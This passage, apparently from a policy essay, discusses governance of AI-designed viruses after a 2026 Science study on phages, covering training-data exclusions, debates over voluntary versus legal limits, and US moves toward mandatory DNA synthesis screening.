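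In August 2026 *Science* published a study by researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, who had used AI to design whole bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. Kovac reports in *AI just created a virus not found in nature* that the models proposed nearly 300 designs, of which 16 worked. The new viruses killed the common bacterium *E. coli*, including strains that had become resistant to the natural virus on which the team based its designs. The team hopes that mixtures of such viruses will treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

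Neither Scientific American report on the study mentions the researchers or the journal withholding anything. By then, withholding would have made little difference, because the preprint had been on bioRxiv since September 2025, the model was open for anyone to use, and other people had already adapted it for new tasks. *Science* could still refuse to endorse the work, but it could not stop it from circulating.

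The main precaution came much earlier, when the models' developers voluntarily left viruses that infect people, other animals or plants out of the training data. No outside body judged what to exclude. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University praised the exclusion in a commentary, also in *Science*, but objected that people may partly undo it by training open models further.

By printing the commentary, *Science* gave the study's readers the objection without withholding the result. Some computer security conferences have similarly attached ethics statements to controversial papers. This approach suits a study whose results are harmless in themselves but raise questions about what comes next. It would not contain a dangerous method, because readers would still have the instructions.

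It is unclear whether the 2024 commitments led to the data exclusion. Brian Hie, who co-wrote the study, signed them, as did Patrick Hsu, who worked on Evo 2, and Alexander Rives, who worked on ESM3. But the signatories did not ask developers to leave out data, and developers worried enough to sign might well have been cautious anyway. Testing the statement's effect would require comparing the signatories with people who built similar models but did not sign.

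### Whether voluntary limits are enough

Some scientists think the existing safeguards are enough. After the Microsoft study was published, one expert told the Science Media Centre, a British service that supplies journalists with scientists' comments, that following the available recommendations would keep the situation under control. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who signed the 2024 commitments as a supporter, wanted rules for the machines that make biological molecules, "not the AI research itself", DailyAI reported. The protein designers thought the benefits of sharing scientific methods far outweighed the risks.

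Others worry about delay. Alexanian told Scientific American that policymakers fear overregulation would stop useful research. The long waits for NIH genetic data show that this fear is reasonable, since a doctoral student who waits six months for an access committee's decision may have to change projects. Bloomfield and colleagues share some of this concern. They want nearly all biological data to stay freely available, and they propose deadlines and appeals because earlier systems lacked them.

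People who want legal limits reply that voluntary limits restrain only careful researchers. Inglesby and Hanke asked for new oversight by NIH and international bodies such as the World Health Organization. Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University, told Scientific American that researchers should not extend the bacteriophage work to viruses that infect more complex organisms without safeguards. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London said that laboratories already have many rules and the difficulty is connecting them to design work done on computers. According to Berke, US lawmakers seem to be waiting for a "shocking demonstration" before they act.

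Both sides rely on DNA screening, so they disagree less than it seems. LeCun and the protein designers can support open research as long as somebody checks what people make from it. But as of 2026 no US law requires every DNA company to screen, and the Microsoft study found gaps in the screening. The best argument against restricting papers and data is therefore also an argument for making screening compulsory.

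Waiting is also riskier with controls on data than with screening. A government can tighten screening after a new danger appears, and the stricter rule will apply to the next order, but it cannot recall data once people have copied them. This is a reason to decide early about the small class of data at the top levels, even though there is little evidence about what models learn from them. Opponents can object that, if so little evidence were enough, almost anything could be restricted. That objection has force against a broad rule, but less against one that leaves nearly all data unrestricted and lets researchers appeal.

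### The June 2026 letter to Congress

On 4 June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined scientists, former security officials and the heads of several DNA companies in asking Congress for a law requiring DNA synthesis screening. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that helped organise the letter, published it as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The US commission on emerging biotechnology counted 69 signatories that week (NSCEB, 2026), and many more academics signed later. In Fortune, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) remarked that the AI company heads were asking for protection against a threat their own technology had helped create.

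The signatories wanted every maker of synthetic DNA to check orders and customers, and keep records so investigators could trace a dangerous product to its source. They also wanted manufacturers of DNA-making machines to carry out checks. They described the evidence about present danger from AI as "genuinely mixed", but argued that the case for screening did not depend on any view of AI. Scientists had recognised the need for decades, and many large companies already screened voluntarily.

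This collective action made a clear demand of an identifiable body, unlike the 2025 forum statement. But researchers were only some of the signatories, who asked for no limits on papers, data sets or AI models. The AI companies gave up very little by signing, because the cost of screening falls on DNA suppliers. The suppliers that signed also had something to gain, since firms that screen compete with firms that save money by not screening. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, names regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself, as one risk of such legislation. A law could reduce that risk by having a public agency test the screening software.

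Later that month Senator Jon Ossoff cited the letter when he wrote to the White House science office about suppliers that might not screen thoroughly or keep records (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). House members introduced a DNA security bill on 31 August, which is still with the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026). A bipartisan Senate bill has not become law either.

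The White House acted before Congress, issuing a national DNA screening policy on 5 November. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use screening software that a government agency has verified, check their customers and keep records for at least eight years. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

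The letter's signatories deserve little credit for this policy. President Trump ordered it in May 2025, more than a year before they wrote, and officials issued it 15 months after his deadline. The letter may have hurried them, but the order alone is enough to explain why they acted.

The policy also leaves out private laboratories, companies and individuals who take no federal money, the people the signatories most wanted to include. These buyers can still use any supplier, and a supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced, would cover every company that sells to US customers, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. Hopkins expects foreign suppliers to adopt screening, even without a treaty, if they need it to sell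 in the United States.

The signatories had asked Congress to act in its current session, which is almost over. In November NTI's writers were already aiming for a law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. On 3 December the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and other organisations sent lawmakers another joint letter, urging them to pass the Cotton and Klobuchar bill (Targeted News Service).
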